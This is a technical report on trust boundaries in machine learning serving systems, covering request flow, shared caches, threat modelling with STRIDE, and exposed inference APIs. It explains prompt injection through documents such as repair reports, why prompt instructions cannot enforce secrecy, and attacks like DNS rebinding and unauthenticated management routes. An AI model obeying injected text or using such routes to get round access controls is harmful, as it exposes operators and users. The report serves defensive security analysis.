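# Trust boundaries and attack paths in machine learning serving systems

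## How a model is served, and what trust boundaries and attack paths are

A serving system is the software and hardware that runs requests through a trained machine learning model and returns the results. The model may be a classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories (such as spam or not spam), or a language model, which continues a text. Most users of large language models do not run the models themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the accelerators, data and engineering capacity that training and inference (running a trained model on new inputs) require. Instead, a provider hosts the model and sells access through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that other programs may send.

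Several parties with different interests meet in one serving system. Zhou and colleagues list four besides the provider: developers who build applications on the API, end users of those applications, outsiders whose web pages and files reach the model, and intermediaries such as resellers, who relay traffic between developers and providers. Suppliers of training data and model files are further upstream. Each party has something to lose on machines that someone else controls or shares. An analyst has to know the path a request takes through the system before identifying where the system trusts one of them too much.

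### The route of one request

When a developer's application uses a language model to answer customers' questions, the application is the client. It combines the developer's standing instructions, the customer's question and sometimes documents fetched for that question into a prompt, the text that the model will continue. It then sends the prompt over HTTP.

The request first reaches the gateway, which receives outside requests, checks credentials and limits, and passes requests inward. In a commercial service the gateway also handles billing, usually by the token, a word or fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. The gateway is often a separate product from the inference engine, the program that loads the model's weights (its learned numbers) and computes its outputs. Makers of inference engines assume that a gateway is present. For example, NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment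 Considerations* for Triton, an engine that serves classifiers and many other kinds of model, describe a typical deployment in which a gateway or proxy handles authorization, access control and encryption, and Triton receives "only trusted, validated requests". OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* give similar advice for a different model server. An operator who connects such an engine directly to the internet may therefore be missing checks that its developers expected to happen elsewhere.

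After a request passes the gateway, the serving system preprocesses it. Yucesoy and Li (2025), in *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)*, follow a request through vLLM, an open-source inference engine for language models that their company, Ubicloud, runs for its cloud customers. The engine's API server handles the HTTP traffic and, if the operator has configured an API key, checks the caller's key, a secret string that identifies an account. A tokenizer then turns the text into a list of token numbers. For a classifier, this step might instead resize an image or fill in a row of numeric features. The API server gives the request an identifier and sends it to the engine core, which runs as a separate process.

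The engine core puts the request in a waiting queue and works in a loop. *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's analysis of the engine's code as of August 2025, describes three stages in each turn of the loop. A scheduler picks the requests to advance, the model runs once over all of them (a forward pass), and the engine appends the new tokens and checks whether any request has finished. Running several requests in one pass is called batching, and it keeps expensive hardware busy. Yucesoy and Li give an example with three requests of 3, 5 and 12 prompt tokens and a budget of 10 tokens per pass. The first pass can process all of the first two prompts and 2 tokens of the third. The second pass produces one answer token for each of the first two requests, which leaves room for 8 of the 10 tokens remaining in the third prompt. The last 2 prompt tokens wait for a third pass.

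Those three requests may come from three unrelated companies. Gordic explains that vLLM joins their tokens into one long sequence and uses position indices and attention masks (tables of which tokens each token may draw on) to restrict each request to its own part. The customers in a batch share a machine and its memory, so only correct bookkeeping in software keeps them apart.

The same holds for the KV cache. As a language model reads a token, it computes vectors called keys and values at every layer, and all later tokens draw on them. The engine stores these intermediate results so that it need not compute them again for each new token. vLLM divides the memory for them into blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. For a standard model, one block at one layer takes up

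2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number),

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and heads are the parallel units of the model's attention mechanism. With 8 heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers that comes to 65,536 bytes, and a model has dozens of layers. Memory is therefore scarce, and all requests on an engine draw blocks from one pool. When the pool runs short, the engine can evict a lower-priority request and recompute its cache later, which means that one customer's long prompt can slow down another customer's answer.

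Prefix sharing, which vLLM enables by default, lets one request reuse the cache of another that began with the same text. vLLM computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for every full block. Each hash covers the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so two equal hashes indicate that the whole text up to that point is the same. If a new prompt starts with text that the engine has already processed, the engine reuses the stored blocks and computes only the rest. When a request ends, its blocks return to the pool, but later requests can still reuse them until the engine needs the space.

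Once the model has read the prompt, it scores every possible next token, and the engine picks one according to the caller's settings. This repeats until the model emits an end marker, the answer reaches its length limit, or a stop phrase chosen by the caller appears. The API server converts the tokens back to text and sends the text token by token or all at once. It also returns the reason for stopping, a count of the tokens used and, where the service offers them, log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated the tokens. A classifier returns a label, often with a confidence score. Zhou and colleagues observe that the interface determines how much information an adversary gets, including response time.

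Finally, the system writes logs. It needs a usage record for billing, and operators may also keep traces of individual requests to find faults. These records can contain data that the customer assumed would not be stored. NVIDIA recommends turning off tracing and metrics where an operator does not need them, to avoid capturing or exposing sensitive information.

The route for a classifier is shorter. In NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture*, a request goes to the model's scheduler, which may batch it, then to a backend (the module that runs models of that type), and the outputs go back to the caller. Serving a language model adds three complications. First, instructions and data share one channel, the prompt, whereas a classifier's input is only data. Second, requests leave state in caches that other requests use. Third, the computation a request needs varies widely. A typical classifier makes one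 forward pass over an input of fixed size, while a language model makes roughly one pass per token of its answer, after processing a prompt that may be as short as a sentence or as long as a book.

### What sits beside the route

Much of a serving system is not involved in handling ordinary requests. The model store holds the files that the engine loads its models from. In Triton, this is a directory tree called the model repository. The management API loads, changes or deletes models, but does not query them. Monitoring consists of health endpoints, which report whether the server is up, and metrics on load, throughput and delay.

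The worker processes do the computing. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, each graphics processor (GPU) has one worker, which loads the weights and runs the forward passes. A server with four GPUs typically runs six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. A deployment on eight GPUs with four copies of the model has seventeen. All of these processes exchange messages, which cross a network when the deployment spans several machines.

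Diagrams of serving systems can easily omit the side components that end users don't need to access, such as the model repository and the interface for loading models. These components often give more control over the system than the query interface does. Some Triton backends execute code they find in the model repository, with the same file access, credentials and network access as the server process, and NVIDIA states that Triton does not sandbox this code. Anyone who can write to the repository, or tell a server to load a new model, may be able to run their own programs on the server.

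### The terms of the analysis

A principal is a person, organisation or program that acts in the system with its own rights and interests, such as a developer with an API key or a script that installs a new model every night. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between principals or components with different levels of trust, such as the connection between the public internet and the gateway. Zhou and colleagues identify five trust boundaries in a language model service.

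An enforcement point is a component that checks what crosses a trust boundary and can refuse it, such as a gateway that rejects revoked keys. It may not cover the whole boundary. For example, vLLM's built-in API key check protects only some of the server's routes. A boundary can also have no enforcement point. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a fetched web page deserve very different amounts of trust, but Zhou and colleagues argue that nothing in current models enforces this difference inside the prompt, because all three are tokens in the same sequence.

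The gateway usually controls access through two decisions, authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who is calling. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access. In a serving system, the gateway might match an API key to a customer account. Authorization determines what that caller may do, and NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity treats it as a decision to grant access. The gateway might let the customer query a model but not delete it. Neither decision establishes that the content of a request is safe. NVIDIA tells operators to treat values from authenticated and authorized callers as untrusted until they have validated them for the intended use, for example before the server fetches a web address supplied by a caller.

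An attacker can damage a serving system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, three categories that NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) took from US law. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those with a right to it, and a serving system loses it when one customer reads another's prompts or an outsider copies the weights. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. Swapping a file in the model store violates integrity, and in this report so do inputs designed to make a model answer wrongly. Availability means timely and reliable access, which users can lose when one caller's requests use up shared memory. The literature on attacks against machine learning uses nearly the same categories but replaces "confidentiality" with "privacy", as in the OECD's summary of NIST's taxonomy.

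NIST's (2025) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning also sorts attackers by their capabilities and knowledge. Two cases come up throughout the field, white-box and black-box access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, like an intruder who has copied them from the model store. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like any paying customer. An attacker who has the weights can try a million inputs on a private machine, where the provider can't limit or log them.

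An attack path is a sequence of steps from an attacker's starting position to an asset, in which each step makes the next possible. In a hypothetical case, an attacker with a foothold on a company's office network reaches a management API that requires no credentials. The attacker uses it to load a model file containing code, which then reads customers' prompts from the server's memory. A reviewer who saw only the missing credential check might call it a minor lapse on an internal network, even though it helps expose customers' prompts.

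### The claim to test

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), an early guide for security reviews at Microsoft, argues that failing to address traditional software threats helps enable attacks specific to machine learning, and that many attacks "begin with legitimate access to APIs". It gives no count to support "many". It catalogues attack types and remedies, drawn largely from research papers, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how common they are.

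Attacks that exploit software weaknesses and attacks that use legitimate access call for different defences. An operator can patch a software weakness, but can only restrict, meter and monitor legitimate access, because that is what the provider sells. An attack may also combine the two by using legitimate access to trigger a software failure. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports failures of isolation, performance and availability in real inference engines under valid API traffic. It concludes that concurrency, caching and scheduling should be treated as isolation boundaries in their own right.

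Some attacks don't fit the claim well. Marshall and colleagues themselves called data poisoning, the corruption of training data, the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, and a poisoner may need no access to the serving system. Their own example does start with an ordinary weakness, a database flaw in a website, but the website belongs to a data supplier. A harder case is an outsider who plants instructions in a public web page and waits for a language model to read them, because that person holds no API key and exploits no programming error in the usual sense. Whether the missing boundary inside the prompt counts as a software weakness is partly a question of definition, but it matters for the remedy, since no vendor can currently ship a patch that adds the boundary.

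## Drawing the system and marking its trust boundaries

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what an attacker could do to it and how its owners should respond. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) outlines the practice with four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. For a serving system, a diagram answers the first question, and an analyst cannot ask what might go wrong at a connection that the diagram leaves out.

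### The procedure

The analyst first lists the system's assets, principals, processes, data stores and listening ports. Zhou and colleagues sort the assets of a language model service into six classes: the model (weights, architecture and settings), application assets such as the developer's standing instructions, user data, training and customization data, the model's behaviour, and service resources such as computing time and billing. Behaviour and resources are easy to leave out because no file contains them, but an attacker can damage them by getting a model to break its refusal policy or by running up another customer's bill.

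A listening port is a numbered address at which a program waits for network connections. The analyst should list the listening ports on the running machines and then compare them with the design documents, because an engine may open a port for metrics or model management that nobody put in the design.

The analyst then turns the inventory into a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the one under review), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. The diagram shows every flow with its direction and contents, including flows that customer requests don't trigger, such as the nightly installation of a new model. Flows usually outnumber the other elements. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) models a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails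 and writes market reports with the help of a hosted language model. The paper's diagram has 10 processes, 7 stores, 2 external entities and 27 flows.

Next, the analyst follows each flow and draws a line across it wherever control or trust changes. Control changes when a different person, organisation or team runs the other end. Trust can change even when control does not, for example when one team runs both a public web server and a database that holds every customer's records.

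At each boundary line, the analyst names the enforcement point or writes "none". The entry has to give a component and the specific check it performs. "Gateway" alone is too vague, because a gateway may check a caller's key but not the size of the request. "None" may be acceptable, for example between two processes that run under one account on the same machine, but someone should be able to explain why.

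The analyst also writes down the assumptions behind the diagram. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) gives two typical examples, that an authentication mechanism exists and that attackers can eavesdrop on the communication channels. Which threats apply depends on these assumptions. If there is no authentication mechanism, for instance, the diagram shows an enforcement point that does not exist.

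Finally, the analyst takes each crossing and asks six questions. They come from STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose name is made of the initials of six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing:** can someone pass as another caller or program here?
- **Tampering:** can someone change what crosses, or what it reaches?
- **Repudiation:** can someone act here and later deny it?
- **Information disclosure:** can someone learn what they have no right to know?
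- **Denial of service:** can someone make the thing behind the crossing unavailable?
- **Elevation of privilege:** can someone gain rights that they did not have before crossing?

In the version that Scandariato and colleagues tested, analysts ask about each element of the diagram instead of each crossing. All six threats apply to a process, only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity, and tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to flows and stores. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarizes an experiment that compared this version with one based on interactions between elements. Teams using interactions did somewhat better, but the differences in productivity and precision were not statistically significant. For a serving system, a practical advantage of working by crossing is that each answer appears next to the name of the component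 that should prevent the threat.

The diagrams in Scandariato and colleagues' study had 14 elements on average, and experts counted an average of 214 applicable threats per diagram. At the speed the study measured, one analyst would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest. To limit this work, Microsoft's method allows reduction, which means treating several elements of the same type as one. In a serving system, this is safe only for elements behind the same enforcement point. Two inference engines that run identical software need separate entries if only one is behind the gateway.

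The same threat can also be more serious at one crossing than at another. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems that use language models, rates severity with CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10. It scores an attack that wastes a service's tokens higher when the attacker needs no privileges than when the attacker needs high privileges.

### The five boundaries of a language model service

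Zhou and colleagues' five trust boundaries give the analyst a list to check a finished diagram against.

**Client and interface.** Everything an outside caller learns or influences passes through this boundary. Besides text and log-probabilities, some services return embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). Response time is also an output, though few diagrams list it. If a provider offers fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), the uploaded examples also cross this boundary and, unlike queries, change a model.

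The diagram needs a trust boundary between tenants, because tenants whose requests share an engine can affect each other through batching, prefix sharing and semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning. A conventional diagram has no arrow between two tenants because neither sends the other anything, so the analyst has to find the components they share and add the arrow.

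A prompt contains text with three levels of privilege. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the end user's input and then text from web pages, documents and tools. The boundary between developer and user determines whether a user can override the application's rules, while the one between user input and outside text separates instructions from data.

**Customer and provider.** The customer hands over data and gets back answers, along with claims about which model produced them and how many tokens it used. Zhou and colleagues define honest service with two conditions that must hold for every request x:

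D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε, and cost(x) = price(tokens(x)).

S(x) is the distribution of answers that the service gives, and M(x) is the distribution that the model in the contract would give. D is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model can violate the first condition, and one that misreports the token count violates the second. A customer who sees only individual answers cannot detect either violation.

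The **supply chain** boundary lies between the provider and the suppliers of its training text, software libraries, checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model).

The parties on each side of a trust boundary depend on how the provider delivers the service. In a private deployment, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, so the provider's most valuable asset is on someone else's machines. A reseller adds a party between the customer and the provider, and the customer usually cannot verify which model the reseller is passing on.

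In Microsoft's 2019 guide, Marshall and colleagues told reviewers to assume that an attacker had compromised both the training data and its provider, and to ask how they would know. They also asked which partners could call a model, whether a partner could build a product on top of it, and how quickly Microsoft could revoke a partner's access. These questions fit the supply chain and the client interface well, but the guide has none about customers who share an engine or about instructions and data that share a prompt. Both problems became much more important once companies began serving language models.

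### Why nothing enforces the boundary inside the prompt

A gateway can separate a caller's key from the rest of a request because the key arrives in its own field. A prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, without separate fields. The application can put markers between the parts of the prompt, but the model processes those markers as tokens too. Earlier tokens all influence later ones through the same computation, and no step checks a token's origin and blocks its influence.

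Model developers train models to rank the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and those in documents last. This training makes a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but it does not add a component that enforces the ranking. Adding an instruction to ignore commands in documents has the same weakness, because the instruction is only more text in the same sequence. Zhou and colleagues make this point about system prompts that include an instruction to keep the prompt secret.

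An attention mask keeps the requests in a batch apart, but it can't separate the parts of a prompt in the same way, because a model has to read a document to summarise it. Masking only the document's instructions and leaving its facts visible would require first identifying which words are instructions, which is the problem the mask was meant to solve.

The analyst therefore writes "none" at this boundary and follows the data flow to the next place where ordinary software can block something, usually where the model's output triggers an action. Prompt injection, planting instructions in text that a model will read, does less damage if the program that receives the model's output can reject that output.

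### A worked example

Suppose an insurer runs two models on one cluster. A classifier sorts photos of damaged cars into "repairable" and "write-off". A language model summarises each claim from the policyholder's statement and the garage's repair report. Partner garages hold API keys and send photos and reports through a gateway.

Both models' files are in one model store. An outside supplier delivers a new version of the language model every month, and a script loads it through a management port. The language model uses one KV cache for all garages. A claims program reads the labels and summaries and approves small payments without human review.

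| Crossing | What passes | Enforcement point | A question that exposes a problem | Boundary in the five-part model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage to gateway | API key, photos, repair reports | Gateway: key and request rate | Spoofing: can a former employee still use the garage's key? | Client and interface |
| Gateway to inference engines | Accepted requests | None: the engines answer any machine in the cluster | Spoofing: can another machine send requests directly? | Not included |
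| One garage to another, through the shared cache | Stored results for repeated text, and the time they save | Engine: separates contents, but does not hide response times | Information disclosure: does a fast answer reveal what another garage sent? | Tenant and tenant |
| Repair report to prompt | Text that sits beside the insurer's instructions | None | Elevation of privilege: can a sentence in the report steer the summary? | Levels inside the prompt |
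| Garage to insurer | Customers' names, photos and reports | None in software, only a contract | Information disclosure: who can read the logs, and for how long? | Customer and provider |
| Supplier to model store | New model files | None: the script accepts any file from the supplier's address | Tampering: would anyone notice an altered file? | Supply chain |
| Office network to management port | Commands to load or delete models | None | All six questions (see below) | Not included |
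| Models to claims program | Labels and summaries | None | Tampering: can a false summary release a payment? | Not included |

Three of the eight crossings are not in the five-part model because Zhou and colleagues draw their boundaries between principals who distrust each other, and the insurer owns both ends of these three connections. The five boundaries are useful for checking a diagram, but an analyst who drew only those would miss the management port.

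All six STRIDE questions turn up something at that port:

- **Spoofing:** any program can pass as the installation script, because the port asks for no credentials.
- **Tampering:** whoever connects can replace the classifier with one that labels every car a write-off.
- **Repudiation:** the log records a network address but no name, so an employee who loaded a bad model could deny it.
- **Information disclosure:** the port lists the models and their versions.
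- **Denial of service:** one command deletes a model and stops the service that depends on it.
- **Elevation of privilege:** if a model file can contain code, then permission to load a model is also permission to run programs on the server.

Because the two models share a cluster, code that arrives in a photo model may be able to reach the policyholders' statements that the language model is processing.

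### Three common mistakes

A diagram drawn only by following a request from the garage to the answer leaves out the management port. Starting from the list of listening ports prevents this omission, as does asking how each file in the model store got there.

Another mistake is to treat an internal network as safe. A machine's location on the network reveals little about who can send commands from it. In the insurer's office, the management port accepts connections from a contractor's laptop just as it does from the installation script. The engines have the same weakness inside the cluster. An attacker who takes over any machine there can query both models without a key, bypassing the gateway's limits and logs.

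Scandariato and colleagues saw a similar assumption among their students. In the third year of the study, four teams had to write authentication and authorization requirements before they applied STRIDE. All four assumed that some form of authentication existed. After the STRIDE analysis, they required credentials that are hard to guess, encrypted channels for sending them, and sessions that expire. The evidence is weak because there were only four teams and no control group, but this is the kind of change STRIDE should produce.

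The third mistake is to trust the model's output because it comes from the organisation's own model. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler (2024) argues that designers should treat a language model as a potential threat actor. In his view, designers should give a model that reads untrusted text only the access they would give an attacker, and other programs should validate its output like any other untrusted input. He considers softer controls, such as a second model that monitors the first, useful as additional layers but not as a primary defence.

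The insurer's design therefore needs two changes. The first concerns database access. If the language model looks up claims under an account that can read every claim, a garage that may see only its own claims might get the model to fetch someone else's. The remedy is to run each lookup with the rights of the garage that sent the request. Second, the claims program needs its own enforcement point, such as a rule that no payment may exceed the amount on the garage's invoice, regardless of the summary. The format of an answer can also cause harm. In Brauchler's example, an application produces files of comma-separated values, and one extra comma in the model's answer can corrupt whatever system reads the file.

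Brauchler's advice, taken literally, would rule out many useful products. An e-mail assistant, for example, has to read both private messages and text from strangers. The advice is easiest to follow where the model's task is narrow, as at the insurer.

### What the checklists catch and miss

STRIDE is general, so an analyst who has never seen an attack on a model may not think of one when considering "tampering". Three newer references are more specific. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a Top 10 list of security risks for applications that use language models. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning.

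| Checklist | How it organises threats | What it catches at the insurer | What it misses at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE (six fixed categories) | By the kind of harm at an element or crossing | The open management port, shared garage keys, missing logs | Attacks that need knowledge of models, such as a photo altered to fool the classifier |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications (2025 edition) | By ten common risks | Instructions in repair reports, unchecked summaries, the outside supplier | The photo classifier, and the management port as a problem in its own right |
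| MITRE ATLAS (online, with continuing updates) | By the attacker's aim at each stage and the techniques for reaching it | Steps that an attacker may take before and after reaching a model | Which connections exist in this cluster and what guards them |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025 edition) | By the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Altered photos, poisoned training data, copying of the model | Ordinary faults in networks and access control |

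OWASP's ten risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain vulnerabilities, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), system prompt leakage, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, misinformation, and unbounded consumption of resources. *LLM in the Middle* matches its STRIDE entries to these categories only where a match is available, so an analyst cannot replace one list with the other. STRIDE should come first because it works from the diagram and so covers connections specific to one system. The other three then supply ideas for each crossing.

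Newer methods combine these elements. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three such methods to the e-mail reporting system and scored the results against OWASP's list. The first extends STRIDE with attacks on models, and the second goes through attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that draws on ATLAS and another OWASP resource. Nine of the ten OWASP categories applied to the system. The STRIDE extension covered three, and the other two covered four each. None of the methods found threats in five categories: supply chain, output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

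Two of those gaps correspond to the rows for the supplier's files and the unchecked summaries in the insurer's table. The study's scope may explain part of the result. The researchers examined only the processes that use a language model and the flows directly in and out of them, and a supplier's files may enter a system elsewhere. They also studied only one system and decided themselves which threats matched which category. Still, a team that relied on one of these methods would need to add the supply chain and the uses of the output by hand.

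Seven of the company's developers read the results and gave ThreatFinderAI the highest ratings on every question. One wrote that the team alone would not have caught data leakage through cloud APIs. None of them had applied the methods, so their ratings do not measure how much work the methods take.

### How many threats analysts find

Scandariato and colleagues' study is the best-known measurement of what STRIDE analysts overlook. In its first two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's distributed system, using about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's catalogue of threats. Two experts marked the reports. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that a team reported, averaged 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.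 In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with access controls, and their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31.

Teams varied widely around these averages, with one overlooking 2 threats and another 52. Without the best team, average recall in the first two years would have been about 0.29. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. Denial of service was the worst category, where teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. This is a concern for language model services, because a single long request can tie up a lot of hardware.

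The participants were students, although they had more training than Microsoft's practitioners typically received at the time. A more serious limitation is that the experts measured recall against a catalogue. A missed threat counted the same whether it was trivial or disastrous, and a threat outside the catalogue did not count. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) examined priority in an industrial case study. Participants who assessed risk early found twice as many high-priority threats as those who assessed it at the end. The latter group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. The study found no difference in productivity or timeliness in finding high-priority threats, so early assessment may have helped mainly by keeping people working on serious scenarios for longer.

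Researchers have since tested whether language models can find what people miss. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications deliberately built with a total of 70 known vulnerabilities. They gave architecture and data flow diagrams to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and to Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat on a tool's list described it or the condition that made it exploitable. ThreMoLIA's best configuration covered 65 of the 70, and Microsoft's tool covered 39.

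Microsoft's tool missed all 10 vulnerabilities in an AI customer-support feature. Those 10 explain less than half of the gap, since ThreMoLIA still led 55 to 39 on the other 60. The scoring favours tools that produce long lists, because irrelevant threats were not penalised. ThreMoLIA's best configuration also merged the results of two runs on the larger application, while Microsoft's tool ran once. With only a data flow diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of that application's 63 vulnerabilities, against 35 for Microsoft's tool. Both applications are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of them, and the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

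Other trials are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference data, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

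The findings disagree partly because they were measured against different standards. Applications built for security training contain well-known faults that probably appeared many times in a language model's training data, while an expert's list for an unusual system contains threats specific to that system's design. A forgotten connection between two parts of a serving cluster is closer to the threats on the expert's list.

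Two further studies tested the narrower task of sorting threats in 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best was right 72% of the time. Those models are well behind current ones. But *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations and found that larger models generally did better, though not consistently and not by enough to make them reliable.

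None of these trials used a serving system like the insurer's, so the percentages do not carry over directly. Separate passes find different vulnerabilities, which is more useful for an analyst to know. In Adamov and colleagues' larger application, two runs of the same tool covered 54 and 52 vulnerabilities, and 58 together. Two people who mark up the diagram separately, then compare their notes with each other and with a language model's list, should miss less than one person who spends longer on it. Neither a colleague nor a model can find the management port from a diagram that omits it, so someone still has to check the diagram against the machines' open ports.

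## Checking who can reach the API, and with what rights

The test determines which callers can send requests to each program in the serving system and what each caller can make that program do. Its first step is comparing the diagram with the machines' open ports.

### The test, step by step

The analyst makes two lists of listening ports, one from outside the network and one from inside. For the outside list, the analyst tries every port on each of the organisation's public addresses from a machine on an unrelated network, rather than from an office computer, because firewalls often make exceptions for the office. For the inside list, the analyst checks the operating system of each machine to see which programs are listening, on which port and at which address. A program bound to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from its own machine, while one bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts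 them through every network the machine is connected to. If a port bound to 0.0.0.0 is missing from the outside list, something such as a firewall rule is blocking outside connections, and the analyst should find out what it is.

A program's messages can be wrong about which address a server listens on, so they can't replace the operating system's list. NemoClaw, an NVIDIA tool that installs an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software), can run the agent's model on a local copy of Ollama, a popular inference engine. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) reports that NemoClaw's installer printed a message saying it was using Ollama "on localhost", which suggests loopback, although the installer had bound Ollama to 0.0.0.0.

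The analyst then tests each route, a path on the server that leads to one function, such as answering a prompt or deleting a model. One port can serve dozens of routes. The analyst sends each route a request without a key, then with a revoked key, an ordinary customer's key and an administrator's key, and notes whether the route requires a credential, whose credentials it accepts and which actions they permit. An HTTP status code of 401 means the request lacked a valid credential, and 403 means the server refused this caller. A 404 ("not found") is ambiguous, because some servers return it to hide routes from callers who are not allowed to use them.

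To check destructive routes safely, a tester needs a test copy of the system or a harmless request, such as one to delete a model that doesn't exist. If the server replies that it can't find the model, the request has probably passed access control.

Finally, the analyst repeats the requests while going around the gateway, sending them straight to the engines and management ports from other machines in the cluster and in the office. At the insurer, the results might look like this:

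| Request | Sent from | Without a key | With a garage's key | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a photo, through the gateway | Internet | Refused | Accepted | Works as designed |
| Classify a photo, straight to the engine | Another machine in the cluster | Accepted | Accepted | Callers can avoid the gateway's limits and logs |
| List the loaded models | Office network | Accepted | Accepted | Anyone in the office can see names and versions |
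| Delete a model that doesn't exist | Office network | "No such model" | "No such model" | The management port has no access control |

An analyst who tested only from the internet would have stopped after the first row and concluded that the insurer's access control works.

### Missing and incomplete checks

Ollama's API has no built-in authentication. By default Ollama listens only on loopback, which limits the danger, but *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) points out that its documented setup for several users binds it to every network interface. An operator can therefore follow the instructions and end up with an open server. Anyone who reaches that server can run, replace or delete its models. Before version 0.17.1, they could also read the server's memory through a flaw in how Ollama loads model files, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows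 Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). The usual remedy is to put a proxy that requires credentials in front of Ollama. *InferD* notes that Ray, a framework for spreading computation over many machines, likewise relies on the operator's firewall to protect its control interface.

Even when a program has authentication, its developers may have to add the check to each route, and omitting it from one can expose the server. Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models, had a route for validating user-submitted code that ran some of that code on the server without requiring credentials. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw Added to CISA KEV List Amid Ongoing Exploitation Evidence* (2025) gives the flaw, CVE-2025-3248 (its identifier in a public list of known vulnerabilities), a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,156 exposed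 Langflow servers. Of these, 360 appeared to run a vulnerable version and up to 509 did not show their version.

A route can also check that the caller has an account without checking what that account is allowed to do. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications one interface to many model providers and stores the keys for all of them. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that CVE-2026-35029 let any user, even one with read-only access, reach administrative functions and take over the gateway. A second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, let any user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to another server, which would receive the provider keys. A test without a key would find neither flaw, because the server correctly rejects requests that lack one. The analyst has to log in as the least privileged user and try the administrator's routes.

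An engine behind the gateway that also accepts direct requests is harder to notice. All normal traffic passes through the gateway, so the gateway's logs look complete even when other machines in the cluster can query the engine without a key, as they could at the insurer.

### Local services and the browser

A web browser can reach an inference engine running on the same computer, and the browser runs code from every site its user visits. Developers who run an engine on their own computer often assume that only they can reach it.

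A browser normally stops a page on one site from reading another site's replies. It tells sites apart by name, such as example.com, while the domain name system (DNS) translates each name into a numeric address. The owner of a name can change its address at any time. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a visitor loads a page from the attacker's server, and the attacker then points the site's name to 127.0.0.1. The browser still treats requests to that name as requests to the same site, but they now go to programs on the visitor's own computer.

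Ollama has two checks against this. One looks at the Host header, which contains the name the browser used, and rejects names that aren't local. The other compares the Host header with the Origin header, which identifies the page that made the request. Itach and Luz found that Ollama skips the Host check whenever it is bound to an address other than loopback. NemoClaw had bound it to 0.0.0.0 because the agent ran inside a container, an isolated environment that can't reach the host machine's loopback address. That left only the comparison, which the attacker's request passed because both headers contained the attacker's domain name.

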